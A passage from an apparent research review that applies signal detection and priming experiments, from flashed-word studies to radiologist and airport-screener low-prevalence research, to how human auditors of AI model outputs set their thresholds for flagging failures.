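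A memory this short would be a serious problem where failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer believes that 2% of outputs are failures, and one confirmed failure then counts for a fifth of her new estimate. Her estimate jumps to about 22%, but the true chance is 10% in the grouped queue and 2% in the shuffled one. She would need to see seven clean outputs in a row before it fell below the 4.6% break-even point. This is an extrapolation, since Norton and colleagues never used probabilities below 20%. People may well average over a longer stretch when one category is rare. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (2015) provides some evidence for such flexibility, since its participants adapted, though imperfectly, to how often the situation they were judging changed.

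Reviewers also lack the feedback those observers had. They rarely find out whether a flag was correct, and almost never learn about a miss. A reviewer who judges how common failures are from her own flags will treat her false alarms as evidence that failures have become common. She will then flag more outputs and take those flags as further evidence.

Besides base rates, recent examples can also move a criterion. In an earlier experiment, Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, kept the categories stable for a whole block, and their ten observers still adjusted the criterion after recent items, even after long practice. In the model that did best overall, people keep a running average of each category, weighted towards recent examples, and put the criterion halfway between the two averages. If reviewers did the same, seeing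 a glaring failure would raise their idea of a typical failure and move the threshold up, making them more lenient about what counts as a failure. Only a subtle failure would move the threshold down and make them stricter.

### How people respond to costs and instructions

The best threshold depends on payoffs as well as odds, but people adjust less to payoffs. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two briefly shown squares contained more dots. Sometimes a cue said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Sometimes it said that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Both cues justify the same shift for a given d′. When the cue came before the dots and favoured the left, the median criterion was 0.58 for the probability cue, against a best value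 of 0.76, and only 0.19 for the reward cue, against 0.69. (The probability cue was actually right on 66% of trials, which made 0.58 slightly too large a shift, but participants weren't told this.) Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, also summarise older human experiments as showing that people shift their criteria too little, and come closer to the best value for probabilities than for rewards.

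If this carries over to auditing, telling reviewers that a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm will move their thresholds less than it should. They would then be too strict, and a prime that lowered the threshold a little could help by accident, even in a shuffled queue. A reviewer who should be at 1.45 but sits at 2.0 would gain from a drop of 0.5. This is probably the best argument for priming in a random order, though adjusting the instructions or the pay would correct the threshold more dependably.

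Changing reviewers' thresholds may be difficult. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) had students play a "security patrol". The students studied 70 computer-generated "suspicious" people, then tried to pick them out from a larger set of figures so similar that d′ was only about 0.13. On one kind of patrol, calling someone suspicious meant a search and some questions, and the students were told never to miss a suspect. On the other, it meant a violent pursuit, and they were told never to accuse an innocent person. With almost no memory to go on, they could have avoided the forbidden error on each patrol by giving the same answer every time.

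The students did shift their thresholds, but not nearly enough. Without feedback, they accused 39% of the innocent people on patrols where false accusations were forbidden, and missed 31% of the suspects on patrols where misses were forbidden. Feedback reduced the forbidden errors to roughly 25% on average across this task and a similar one with changing base rates, but it increased misses by about 10 points on the patrols where they were forbidden. Only 30% of the people were suspects, and the students seem to have learned this from the feedback and become more reluctant to accuse anyone, despite their instructions. In a second experiment, where 50% were suspects, feedback no longer had this effect.

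Students also fell short of the best threshold when money was at stake. In one condition of the second experiment, correct answers earned 10 cents and the more serious error cost 20. In the blocks that penalised misses, the best threshold under the formula was more than seven standard deviations below the midpoint, which in practice meant answering "old" to everyone. The students' average c was between −0.5 and −0.6 without feedback and about −0.9 with it. In a third experiment, some patrols had no study phase, so there was nothing to remember, but most students still varied their answers. Some explained afterwards that they had "nothing else to go on" and had judged by appearance.

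Kantner and colleagues conclude that people would rather try to be correct on each item than follow a rule that ignores worthless evidence. Reviewers of AI outputs have much better evidence than these students did, so they never need such extreme thresholds. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold drops by only 0.85 standard deviations when the chance of failure rises from 2% to 10%. But the evidence is weak in an audit's hard cases, and *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) found that people's thresholds were further from the best value when the evidence was weaker, whether or not they had autism.

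A more promising approach is to tell reviewers the odds. In the two studies in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), participants tried to detect a touch so faint that they often missed it. Their criterion was about 0.21 lower when they were told that a touch was likely than when they were told it was unlikely. The difference was the same whether they were told once per block of 12 trials or before every trial. A review tool could show the past failure rate for each prompt or attack at the start of its group. The reviewer could then lower her threshold before the first failure instead of after it, and raise it again when the group ends.

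Not everyone would use the information. In Kantner and colleagues' second experiment, the criterion shifted by more than 3.5 in 22 of the 468 tests and by less than 0.1 in 46. *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion* (Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues, 2018) found that people who shifted more in a memory test also tended to shift more in a visual one, and that shifts in response to base rates correlated modestly with shifts in response to payoffs. *Who gives a criterion shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller) found that poor shifters still set extreme criteria for reporting high confidence, which suggests that they can shift further but are unwilling to. An audit team that wants its reviewers to adjust to the odds would therefore have to measure each person's false-alarm rate in groups of outputs with high and low failure rates, because the team average could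 hide people who hardly adjust.

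## Laboratory experiments on priming

Researchers often can't tell from hits and false alarms whether a prime has changed a person's evidence or her threshold. Psychologists studying how people read briefly flashed words partly solved this problem by priming both of the answers a person can give. If priming only makes her favour answers she has already encountered, the two preferences should cancel out, but if it improves her perception, she should still do better than without priming.

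### Choosing between two similar words

In the standard experiment, people study a list of words, usually expecting a memory test. Several minutes later, a word such as LIED flashes on a screen and a pattern immediately covers it. Two words then appear, LIED and DIED, and the person must say which one flashed. The word that flashed is the target and the other is the foil. A person can lean towards one of the two words even though a forced choice like this has no overall threshold to lower.

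*REMI and ROUSE*, by Wagenmakers, Zeelenberg and colleagues, describes what Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon found with this method. When LIED flashed, people were more likely to choose it if they had studied it, and less likely if they had studied DIED. The two effects were about the same size. The pattern hardly changed when the flash was too short for anyone to beat chance, or even when the screen showed meaningless characters instead of a word. Studying can't have helped people see the word in that last case, because there wasn't one.

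In *Bias Effects in Implicit Memory Tasks*, Ratcliff and McKoon (1996) proposed that repetition priming generally occurs because processing an item temporarily changes the mental processes involved, which biases them the next time they run. A year later they published a more exact version, the counter model, which divides the information from the flash into diagnostic and nondiagnostic. The first letter of LIED is diagnostic because it distinguishes the word from DIED, while the other three letters and any visual noise are nondiagnostic. Normally, nondiagnostic information is as likely to count for one word as for the other, but a recently studied word "steals" more than its share. A reviewer would be doing something similar if, after flagging an invented citation, she took an unfamiliar journal name as a sign that another citation was invented, although real citations have unfamiliar journal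 names too.

The table shows why it matters whether an experiment includes trials on which people have studied both words. Its figures are illustrative and assume that a person who has studied neither word is right 75% of the time, that a bias is equivalent to 0.25 standard deviations of evidence, and that better perception adds 0.25 in the second row and 0.10 in the third.

| Effect of studying a word | Neither studied | Target only | Foil only | Both |
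|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 75% | 82% | 66% | 75% |
| Better perception | 75% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Bias and slightly better perception | 75% | 85% | 66% | 78% |

The first and third rows are hard to tell apart without the last column. In both, studying the target helps about as much as studying the foil hurts, as Ratcliff and McKoon had found.

Jeffrey Bowers replied in 1999 that bias does not explain all priming, and reported that people did better with rare words when they had studied both choices. Zeelenberg, Wagenmakers and Raaijmakers then found the same benefit when people listened to words, completed word fragments and identified pictures. In a listening experiment that Wagenmakers and colleagues reproduce, people did best after studying only the target (the correct choice), second best after studying both words, third best after studying neither, and worst after studying only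 the foil (the incorrect choice). In *Testing the counter model for perceptual identification* (2000), studying both choices improved performance when the target was a rare word but not when it was a common one.

McKoon and Ratcliff (2001), in *Counter Model for Word Identification*, accepted that an earlier encounter can improve performance on rare words, and changed the model so that people extract information faster from rare words they have studied. They did not accept Bowers's other main criticism, which concerned choices between words that look nothing alike, such as LIED and SOFA. Ratcliff and McKoon had found little or no priming for such pairs, while Bowers found as much for them as for pairs that look alike. One difference was the instructions, which may have led some people to search their memory for studied words.

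REMI, a model in the chapter by Wagenmakers and colleagues, offers a simple reason why similarity might matter. In REMI, studying a word stores some details of the setting with it. Because these details match the setting of the later test, they add a little extra evidence for the word, whether or not it was the one flashed. LIED and SOFA differ in many features, so the evidence for one over the other varies widely from trial to trial, and the extra evidence changes the answer less often than it does for LIED and DIED, which differ in only a few. If this applies to reviewers, a recent flag should affect their judgment most when a failure and a clean output differ only slightly.

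Even the benefit of studying both words does not prove that people saw the target better. Suppose a person guesses whenever neither word reaches some minimum amount of evidence, which happens on 40 trials out of 100, and she gets half of those right. Studying both words adds a little evidence to each and takes 10 of the 40 trials over the minimum. If she is right on 8 of those 10 instead of 5, her score rises by 3 points, although she got no more information from the flash and only used what she would otherwise have ignored.

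REMI can produce the benefit in this way, and so can the model in *A criterion-shift model for enhanced discriminability in perceptual identification* (2000). In that model, rare words start further from the threshold for identification, and studying them closes some of the gap. This is close to Morton's original idea of a threshold that falls after use, but here the lower threshold makes people more accurate. Wagenmakers and colleagues concede that it is somewhat arbitrary whether to call this bias or better perception, since it depends on where one draws the line between perception and decision.

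In the experiments on words, bias had much larger effects than any that might have come from better perception. If the same holds for auditing, seeing a flagged example would mostly make a reviewer more willing to flag, though it might also slightly improve her ability to detect kinds of failure she has seldom seen.

### Primes immediately before the target

In the experiments above, the prime came minutes before the test. When it comes a second or less before the target, the priming effect can reverse.

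Wagenmakers and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber, Shiffrin, Lyle and Ruys in which two prime words appeared just before a target word flashed, and people then chose which of two words had flashed. One group saw the primes for half a second, treated them as a signal to get ready, and tended to choose the word that had been a prime. The other group first decided whether the primes referred to living things, which took about three seconds, and tended to choose the word that had not been a prime. Both groups did worse when both choices had been primes than when neither had, which is the opposite of what happens after a delay of minutes.

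*Perception and Preference in Short-term Word Priming* (Huber, 2000) explains these results with a model called ROUSE, short for "responding optimally with unknown sources of evidence". The model treats a word as a set of features, such as its letters, each of which is on or off when the person decides. The prime turns a feature on with probability α, the flash with β, and random noise with γ. The person can't tell which of the three turned it on. If she has just seen LIED as a prime, the L she seems to remember from the flash may have come from the prime.

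The sensible response is to discount any feature that the prime could have turned on. A feature that is on counts in favour of a word by the ratio

[1 − (1 − α′)(1 − β)(1 − γ)] / [1 − (1 − α′)(1 − γ)]

where α′ is the person's estimate of α. The top line is the probability that the feature would be on if the word had flashed, and the bottom line is the probability if it had not. For a word that was not a prime, α′ is zero. With β at 0.10 and γ at 0.02, the ratio is then 5.9, which is strong evidence. If the word was a prime and α′ is 0.30, the ratio drops to 1.2, and the feature is almost worthless as evidence.

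If α′ equals α, the discount is right on average and neither word gains from having been a prime. People who only glance at the primes seem to set α′ too low, so they discount too little and favour the primed word. People who have worked on the primes seem to set it too high and favour the unprimed word. When both words are primes, the mistakes cancel, but the primes still turn on features at random in both words, which adds noise and makes the choice harder.

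Showing the prime for longer can produce the reversal without any task. *The elimination of positive priming with increasing prime duration reflects a transition* (Potter, Donkin and Huber) reproduces data from an earlier study in which primes lasted between 17 and 2,000 milliseconds. Short primes raised accuracy when they matched the target and lowered it when they matched the foil. When primes lasted longer than about 150 milliseconds, accuracy instead rose substantially if they matched the foil and fell almost to chance if they matched the target.

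Potter and colleagues also describe a similar reversal in an experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse on yes-or-no memory judgments, which are more like flagging. People had to say whether each test word came from a list they had studied. When the same word appeared as a prime just beforehand, too briefly for them to notice, they said "old" more often both to words from the list (hits) and to new words (false alarms). When they could see the prime clearly, both rates fell.

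ROUSE needs a different value of α′ for each prime duration and does not explain why the estimate changes. Its successor, nROUSE, replaces the estimate with a simulated network of neurons. The network has three layers, for visual features, spelling and meaning, with activity in each calculated every millisecond. A neuron that has been active for a while runs short of the chemicals it uses to signal to others, so its influence temporarily weakens, which is a form of habituation.

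In nROUSE, a person chooses the word that she identifies faster when the two choices appear. The flash of the target normally leaves some activity behind, which makes the target faster to identify. A short prime also leaves activity behind, which speeds up whichever word it matches. A long prime leaves that word's neurons depleted, so the person is slower to identify it and tends to choose the other. This habituation stops the last thing a person saw from blending into the next, but it also gives her trouble seeing the same thing twice in a row.

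Another explanation for the reversal is that people may notice that a word was a prime and deliberately demand more evidence before choosing it. A long prime would then raise the threshold for choosing the word without changing perception. Potter and colleagues tested this by analysing accuracy and response times together, using a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers an answer. A higher threshold makes people slower but more careful, whereas a lower rate of build-up makes them both slower and less accurate. The two changes therefore have different effects on the distributions of response times for right and wrong answers.

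Participants chose between two words, as before, and in a second task said whether a single word matched the target. The researchers fitted nROUSE to each person's accuracy in the first task and used it to predict how easily that person would process words in each condition of the second. The predictions matched the rates at which evidence built up in the second task, but not the thresholds. Long primes had made the word harder to process, rather than simply making people stricter in their judgments.

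This is good evidence against a threshold explanation in this task, because the predictions came from a different set of judgments. The evidence depends on the response-time model separating rate from threshold correctly. The result also complicates the word "bias", because a short prime speeds up processing of the word it matches even when that word is wrong. The prime therefore distorts perception without making it more accurate, much like the illusion that Witt and colleagues simulated.

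Weidemann, Huber and Shiffrin, in *Prime Diagnosticity in Short-Term Repetition Priming*, asked whether people still discount a prime when it usually gives the right answer. They tested 84 students with primes shown for 50 or 1,000 milliseconds, and set how long the target was flashed so that each student was right about 75% of the time without a relevant prime. In one third of the experiment, the prime matched the target three times as often as it matched the foil. In another third the odds were reversed, and in the last third they were even. Nobody told the students about the odds.

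When the prime matches the target three times as often as the foil, it makes sense to favour the primed word. By the formula for the best threshold, a student with 75% accuracy should favour it enough to be right on 93% of trials where the prime matches the target and 44% where it matches the foil, for an overall accuracy of 81% on those trials. The students' choices did shift markedly with the odds, but the longer prime always reduced their preference for the primed word, even in the blocks where favouring it would have improved their accuracy.

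The students were also slow to adapt when the odds changed between blocks. In further experiments, people learned separate odds for short and long primes but not for primes in different colours. Weidemann and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is automatic rather than deliberate. If reviewers adapt in the same way, someone who has spent a morning on a grouped queue may carry the habit into a shuffled one without knowing it.

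Immediate repetition can also lower d′. Huber reviews two sets of experiments in which people saw a word flash and then judged whether a single test word was the same or different. When the test word had also been a prime, people were more inclined to say "same" and worse at telling same from different. Huber points out that d′ can drop even if people saw the flash just as clearly. A prime may add a different amount of evidence on each trial, which spreads out both bell curves and makes them overlap more. For example, if a prime made a reviewer's impressions 20% more variable, d′ would fall from 2 to 1.67 even if the average difference between failures and clean outputs stayed the same.

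### Streaks of the same search

The best evidence that repetition can improve sensitivity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other shapes. Search is faster when the target keeps the same colour from one display to the next. *Temporal Consistency Is Currency in Shifts of Transient Visual Attention* briefly summarises this work, reporting that the benefit is not simply a faster response and can occur in people who are unaware of the repetition. Repetition can also make them perform worse when what they have learned from it conflicts with their instructions.

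Most of these experiments measured only speed, in searches so easy that people made few mistakes. A person who has learned what to expect may answer faster because she requires less evidence, so speed alone can't rule out a lower threshold. Two experiments used brief displays followed by a mask, so that observers made enough mistakes for the researchers to calculate d′. In the first, which used a fairly difficult search, d′ rose as the same type of search was repeated, and performance improved whether or not the target was there. A lower threshold would have improved performance when the target was there but made it worse when the target was absent.

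In the second experiment, observers had to find the one item with a different colour and judge a detail of it. Their d′ again rose with repetition, seemingly because they moved their attention to the target sooner rather than because they saw it more sharply once they were looking at it. The display disappeared in a fraction of a second, so reaching the target sooner gave them more time to look at it.

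This is a real gain in sensitivity, but it came from repeating the type of search, which is not quite the same as having just found a target. An observer could benefit from a run of similar displays even if the last one contained no target. Similarly, a reviewer who checks citations in twenty answers in a row might get better at it even if all twenty are clean. An experiment on flagged examples would therefore need to compare a failure with a clean output of the same type, such as an invented citation with a real one. Comparing an invented citation with an answer that had no citations would mix the effect of seeing a failure with the effect of repeating the search.

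Repetition can also improve perception of the repeated item. *Strongly masked content retained in memory made accessible through repetition* showed people a letter once, five times or ten times, at intervals from 7 milliseconds to about 8 seconds, masked so well that they were barely aware of it. Repetition increased perception of the letter, as measured by ratings of awareness, reports of what people had seen and forced choices. But each repetition gave people another look at the letter they were trying to identify, so the gain is more like the benefit of reading one transcript several times than that of reading different transcripts in a row.

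### Carry-over in recognition tests

A reviewer makes hundreds of judgments in a row, and standard signal detection theory treats each as independent of the last. Malmberg and Annis, in *On the Relationship Between Memory and Perception*, examined this assumption in memory tests where people study a list and then say whether each test item is old or new, a task with the same structure as flagging. They found that people's answers depended on what came before.

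Psychologists call it assimilation when a judgment moves towards the previous one and contrast when it moves away. Both are common in judgments of sights and sounds. For example, people who classify tones as loud or soft say "loud" more often right after saying "loud". In a 1968 experiment with ten levels of loudness, Holland and Lockhead found assimilation to the previous response and contrast with earlier ones.

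One explanation, which Treisman and Williams proposed in 1984, is a moving threshold. Things a person has just encountered are likely to appear again soon, so the threshold shifts to make the last response easier to repeat. A second process gradually returns the threshold to a level that suits the long run, which produces the contrast. The other explanation is carry-over, in which some of the information behind one judgment mixes into the next, changing the evidence but not the threshold.

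A third possibility in memory tests is that testing one item may bring to mind the item next to it on the study list, making that item easier to recognise. This would be a real improvement in memory. To separate it from the other two possibilities, Malmberg and Annis had 90 students learn items in pairs. In one condition, the two members of a pair sometimes came up one after the other in the test. In the other, successive test items had always been at least eight places apart on the study list, so testing one should not have helped with the next. Dependence between answers in the second condition, especially between answers to two new items, would point to assimilation instead of better memory.

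The students also rated their confidence, which can be used to check for carry-over. If evidence lingers, a confident "old" should raise the chance of another "old" more than a hesitant one does. The same check would be easy to run on reviewers who grade outputs from 0 to 3. If evidence lingers for them too, a 3 should affect the next grade more than a 2 does.

Across several experiments, Malmberg and Annis found that successive answers in recognition tests are not independent, and that the pattern of dependence differs from the one in many perception tasks. They argue that the cause therefore lies in memory or perception, not in the decision. Saying "old" or "new" is the same type of decision as saying "loud" or "soft", so a threshold that moves after each response should produce the same pattern in both. This argument is effective against a moving threshold as the full explanation, but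 the threshold could still move in the same way in both tasks while something specific to memory adds to its effect in recognition tests.

They cite an earlier result that a simple change of threshold does not easily explain. Düzel and Heinze found more false alarms after "old" responses than after "new" ones, but no corresponding change in hits. A lower threshold should raise both. If the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 20% while the hit rate stays at 84%, d′ drops from about 2.0 to 1.8. A reviewer who behaved like this after flagging something would raise more false alarms without getting more hits.

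The effects can also be small. In a test by Schwartz and others that used landscape photographs, people were about 4% more likely to give the most confident "old" rating if they had given it to the previous photograph. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in an audit with a few dozen failures.

### From flashed words to model outputs

These experiments used words and shapes that people saw for fractions of a second, whereas a reviewer may spend a minute reading several paragraphs. Some of the mechanisms can hardly apply over that time. In nROUSE, a word is harder to see because the neurons that represent it have just been active, but a reviewer has read hundreds of other words by the time she reaches the second citation. The study-list experiments are a better guide because the prime and the test were minutes apart, with other material between them. They are also the experiments in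 which bias was much larger than any gain in perception.

A similar reversal may still occur in slower judgments, because people can discount a prime they remember. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment on evaluative judgments by Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh, in which people judged in line with the priming event if they couldn't recall it and in the opposite direction if they could. A reviewer can usually recall an output she flagged two minutes ago. If she suspects that it is affecting her, she may overcorrect and let the next doubtful citation pass. It is therefore reasonable to predict either that a flagged example lowers the threshold for flagging, as is usually assumed, or that it raises it. A higher threshold may be more likely when the example was memorable.

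Reviewers can also gather more evidence, which the people in these experiments could not do because the flash ended before they could decide to look harder. A reviewer whose attention goes to a citation can search for the article, and if it exists, her suspicion does no harm beyond the time the search took. Priming could then raise her d′ by changing what she checks, much as the search streaks helped observers by moving their attention sooner. She would get no such benefit with a manipulative tone, where there is nothing to look up.

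An experimenter could adapt the forced-choice method to test whether flagging an example improves reviewers' detection or only biases them. Reviewers would see pairs of answers, one with an invented citation and one with a real citation, and say which contained the invention. Earlier in the queue, they would have flagged an example that resembled the invented citation, the real one, both or neither. Reviewers who had learned where to look would do better when both citations resembled the flagged example than when neither did, but reviewers who merely distrusted anything similar to it would not.

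Detecting the improvement takes many more judgments than detecting the bias. If the effects are as large as those in the third row of the table and the judgments are otherwise independent, an experimenter would need about 80 judgments per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the bias (85% versus 66%), and about 3,000 per condition for the same chance of detecting the improvement (from 75% to 78%). In an experiment of ordinary size, the experimenter could easily find the bias, miss the improvement, and wrongly conclude that priming produces only bias.

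## Experiments with people who search for rare targets

In most of the experiments described so far, about half the trials contained a target. A reviewer of AI outputs may read fifty outputs without a failure for every one that has one, and she decides when to move on to the next. Airport screeners and radiologists work in much the same way. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the cancer rate in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women.

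### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists many later tasks that showed the same effect, including searches for letters, road hazards and skin cancers.

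Radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied this with 100 breast screening cases, half of them with cancer. WBUR (2011) reported that radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when they read all the cases in one sitting, and 30% of the same cancers when they came up during clinical work. Wolfe cautioned that 30% is not their usual miss rate, because the set contained many difficult cases. Radiologists may also concentrate harder in a research session than in ordinary work, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

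People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which compared a prevalence of 2% to 5% with one of about 50%. When targets were rare, the response bias measure c was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The direction of the shift in bias is more certain than its size, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

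People also tend to stop looking sooner when targets are rare, and this can change both d′ and c. Suppose every output has ten citations, and one of them is invented in each failure. The reviewer objects to 90% of the invented citations she checks and 1% of the real ones. If she checks all ten, she flags 91% of failures and 9.6% of clean outputs, for a d′ of 2.6 and a c of about 0. If a long run of clean outputs leads her to stop after six, she flags 57% of failures and 5.9% of clean outputs. Her d′ falls to 1.7 and her c rises to 0.7, although she judges each citation as strictly as before.

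If a flagged example got her to check all ten citations again, her d′ would therefore rise even though she was no better at judging any single citation. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent drop in d′, so stopping early is probably not the main problem in laboratory tasks, where a display may hold only a dozen shapes. Stopping early could matter much more in a transcript that takes twenty minutes to read.

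People expect a rare target less, and they are also primed for it less because they have seen fewer recent examples. To separate these effects, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, had 16 people look for a letter T among Ls. The displays alternated between a type that contained a T 95% of the time and a type that contained one 5% of the time, so people could learn when to expect it. For one group, the T had the same colour in both types, so the frequent Ts could prime the rare ones. For the other group, the rare T had a different colour from the frequent T.

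An eye tracker recorded when people looked at the T. In both groups, people who looked straight at the T were less likely to report it when it was rare than when it was frequent, but the effect was about twice as large when the rare T had its own colour. By this measure, about half of the low-prevalence effect came from a lack of recent examples, which is the part that a flagged example might reverse. However, the repetition seems to have acted on the threshold, because in the best-fitting statistical model it made people more willing to answer "present" whether or not the display contained a T. The estimate is also rough, as each person had only about 16 rare targets to find.

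### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, such as having people search in pairs or forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them helped people detect more rare targets. That method interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It is the nearest laboratory equivalent to showing reviewers flagged examples.

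Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a design in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. At intervals, they also searched ten blocks of 40 extra images, half with a weapon, and got feedback on every answer. People then missed rare weapons no more often than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same, so the blocks had lowered their threshold for reporting a weapon. The method also took a lot of work, since people had to judge 400 extra images, 200 of them with weapons, to improve their performance on 20 real targets.

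Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with cytologists screening for cervical cancer and the other with newly trained airport screeners. In both, the threshold fell and d′ rose. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise d′ only for the kinds of image where rarity had lowered it. This would make sense if the professionals had been ending their searches too early and the bursts made them more thorough, but bursts could also have raised d′ in other ways.

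Chen and Howe tested a more intensive version with students looking for a target that was present in 4% of images. They added enough images with planted targets to raise the overall share to 44%. The students knew about the planted images and got feedback on them. Chen and Howe compared this with the Australian screening system, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. When the target was a fairly distinct letter T, the students with planted targets probably had more hits, and there was weak evidence of a higher d′. When the target was a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve.

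This experiment compared planted targets with a second reader, so it doesn't show how much planted targets would help someone who works alone with or without them. But it does show when a lower threshold causes many false alarms. A leaked password is easy to recognise once a reviewer looks at it, so she can become much readier to flag passwords without raising many false alarms. She will raise more of them if the clean outputs closely resemble the failures, as the background resembled the fuzzy discs in the experiment.

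### Better search or a lower threshold?

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report a series of experiments in which extra displays helped people find rare targets without increasing false alarms. They first had 102 students search for a T that was present in 10% of displays. Some students got 50 extra displays with feedback in one burst, and half of these displays contained a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

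Becker and colleagues think this reflects better sensitivity, but they concede false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or c. The flat false-alarm rate is weak evidence of that, because a lower threshold would hardly have changed it. In their fourth experiment, for example, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. If a lower threshold were the only cause, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.6%, less than one extra false alarm per person over 120 clean displays.

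Their eye-tracking experiment is more convincing. They had 32 students look for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and made 80% of the extra targets one letter and 20% the other. With the extra displays, the share of targets that students missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably. On displays with no target, students also looked first at shapes similar to the more frequent extra target, such as the Ls when Ts had been common. The students had apparently changed where they looked rather than how much evidence they needed once they were looking.

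In another experiment, all the extra targets were the same letter, and students became better at finding that letter but not the other one. They did not become measurably worse at finding the other letter, unlike the reviewer with two detectors and a fixed number of false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues found something similar in 2007. Frequent examples of one tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find guns. A reviewer who has just seen several invented citations may therefore read the reference list first and be no better at finding dosage errors earlier in the text.

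The extra targets also helped when students got no feedback on them, at least for the more frequent kind. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common. Feedback is still useful in practice, because without it students missed about 30% of the extra targets, and the ones they missed couldn't influence them.

Airports already plant false targets with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn that the image was a test once they spot it. An audit team could plant known failures in the same way, and would also learn its reviewers' hit rates. But Becker and colleagues warn that real threats may be too varied for planted images to cover them all, and language model failures are probably even more varied.

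### How long the shift lasts

According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a far more persistent effect. He analysed data from an app on which 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which 20% or 50% showed melanoma, and people got feedback on every answer or on none.

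People were more willing to report melanoma after a block with feedback and frequent melanomas, and less willing after one with feedback and few melanomas. The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not depend noticeably on the time between blocks, which was sometimes a day or more. d′ changed little or not at all, and blocks without feedback had almost no effect on the next one. A shift that lasts overnight is closer to learning how common melanoma is than to priming as defined here. A similar shift could still mislead a reviewer who spends Monday on a batch full of confirmed failures and Tuesday on ordinary outputs.

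In the first experiment in *When one graph judgment leads to another* (Guthrie and Bishara, 2025), 91 students looked at graphs of a patient's cholesterol over 20 days and decided whether a drug started halfway through had raised it. The first 18 graphs in each block came with feedback, and the drug had an effect in 16, 9 or 2 of them. The next 108 came without feedback, and the drug always had an effect in half. The early graphs had a large effect on response bias in the later ones. How well students could tell real effects from random variation depended less on the early graphs than on whether each day's reading tended to resemble the one before. Teams that train new reviewers on a short set of labelled examples should therefore expect the proportion of failures in that set to affect how readily the reviewers flag outputs later.

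### Rare targets without feedback

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found an effect in the opposite direction. People judged whether single dots, ranging from blue to purple, were blue. When blue dots became rarer, people started calling ambiguous dots blue that they would have called purple before. The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals, the closest of these materials to model outputs. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

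Later studies suggest that feedback determines which effect occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which people judged single items. When targets were rare, people became stricter about what counted as a target if they got feedback and more lenient if they didn't. People who get feedback mostly learn that they were right to say "no", so they say it more often. Without feedback, they may start to wonder whether their long run of "no" answers means they are overlooking something.

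The second effect is weaker and less reliable. In Wolfe's study of skin lesions, c fell only from 0.34 to 0.31 when melanomas became rarer and people had no feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. In searches for road hazards, the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback but did not reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested people on immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. It found a strong shift towards "no" with feedback, and Caruso and colleagues report that neither experts nor novices shifted significantly without it. Across all the studies in their meta-analysis, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every trial.

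Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results probably exaggerate how much evidence they require before flagging an output when failures are rare. Some may even start flagging trivial faults after a long run of good outputs. A flagged example with a glaring fault could then make them flag less, as the running-average model of Norton and colleagues predicts.

### The pull of the previous image

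In the burst experiments, people saw many targets before their threshold changed. A single image can also influence how people perceive the next one, an effect called serial dependence. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, recruited 15 radiologists at a conference and analysed data from the 13 who finished. On each trial, a blurred grey shape representing a lesion appeared on part of a mammogram for half a second. The radiologist then adjusted a second shape to match the first.

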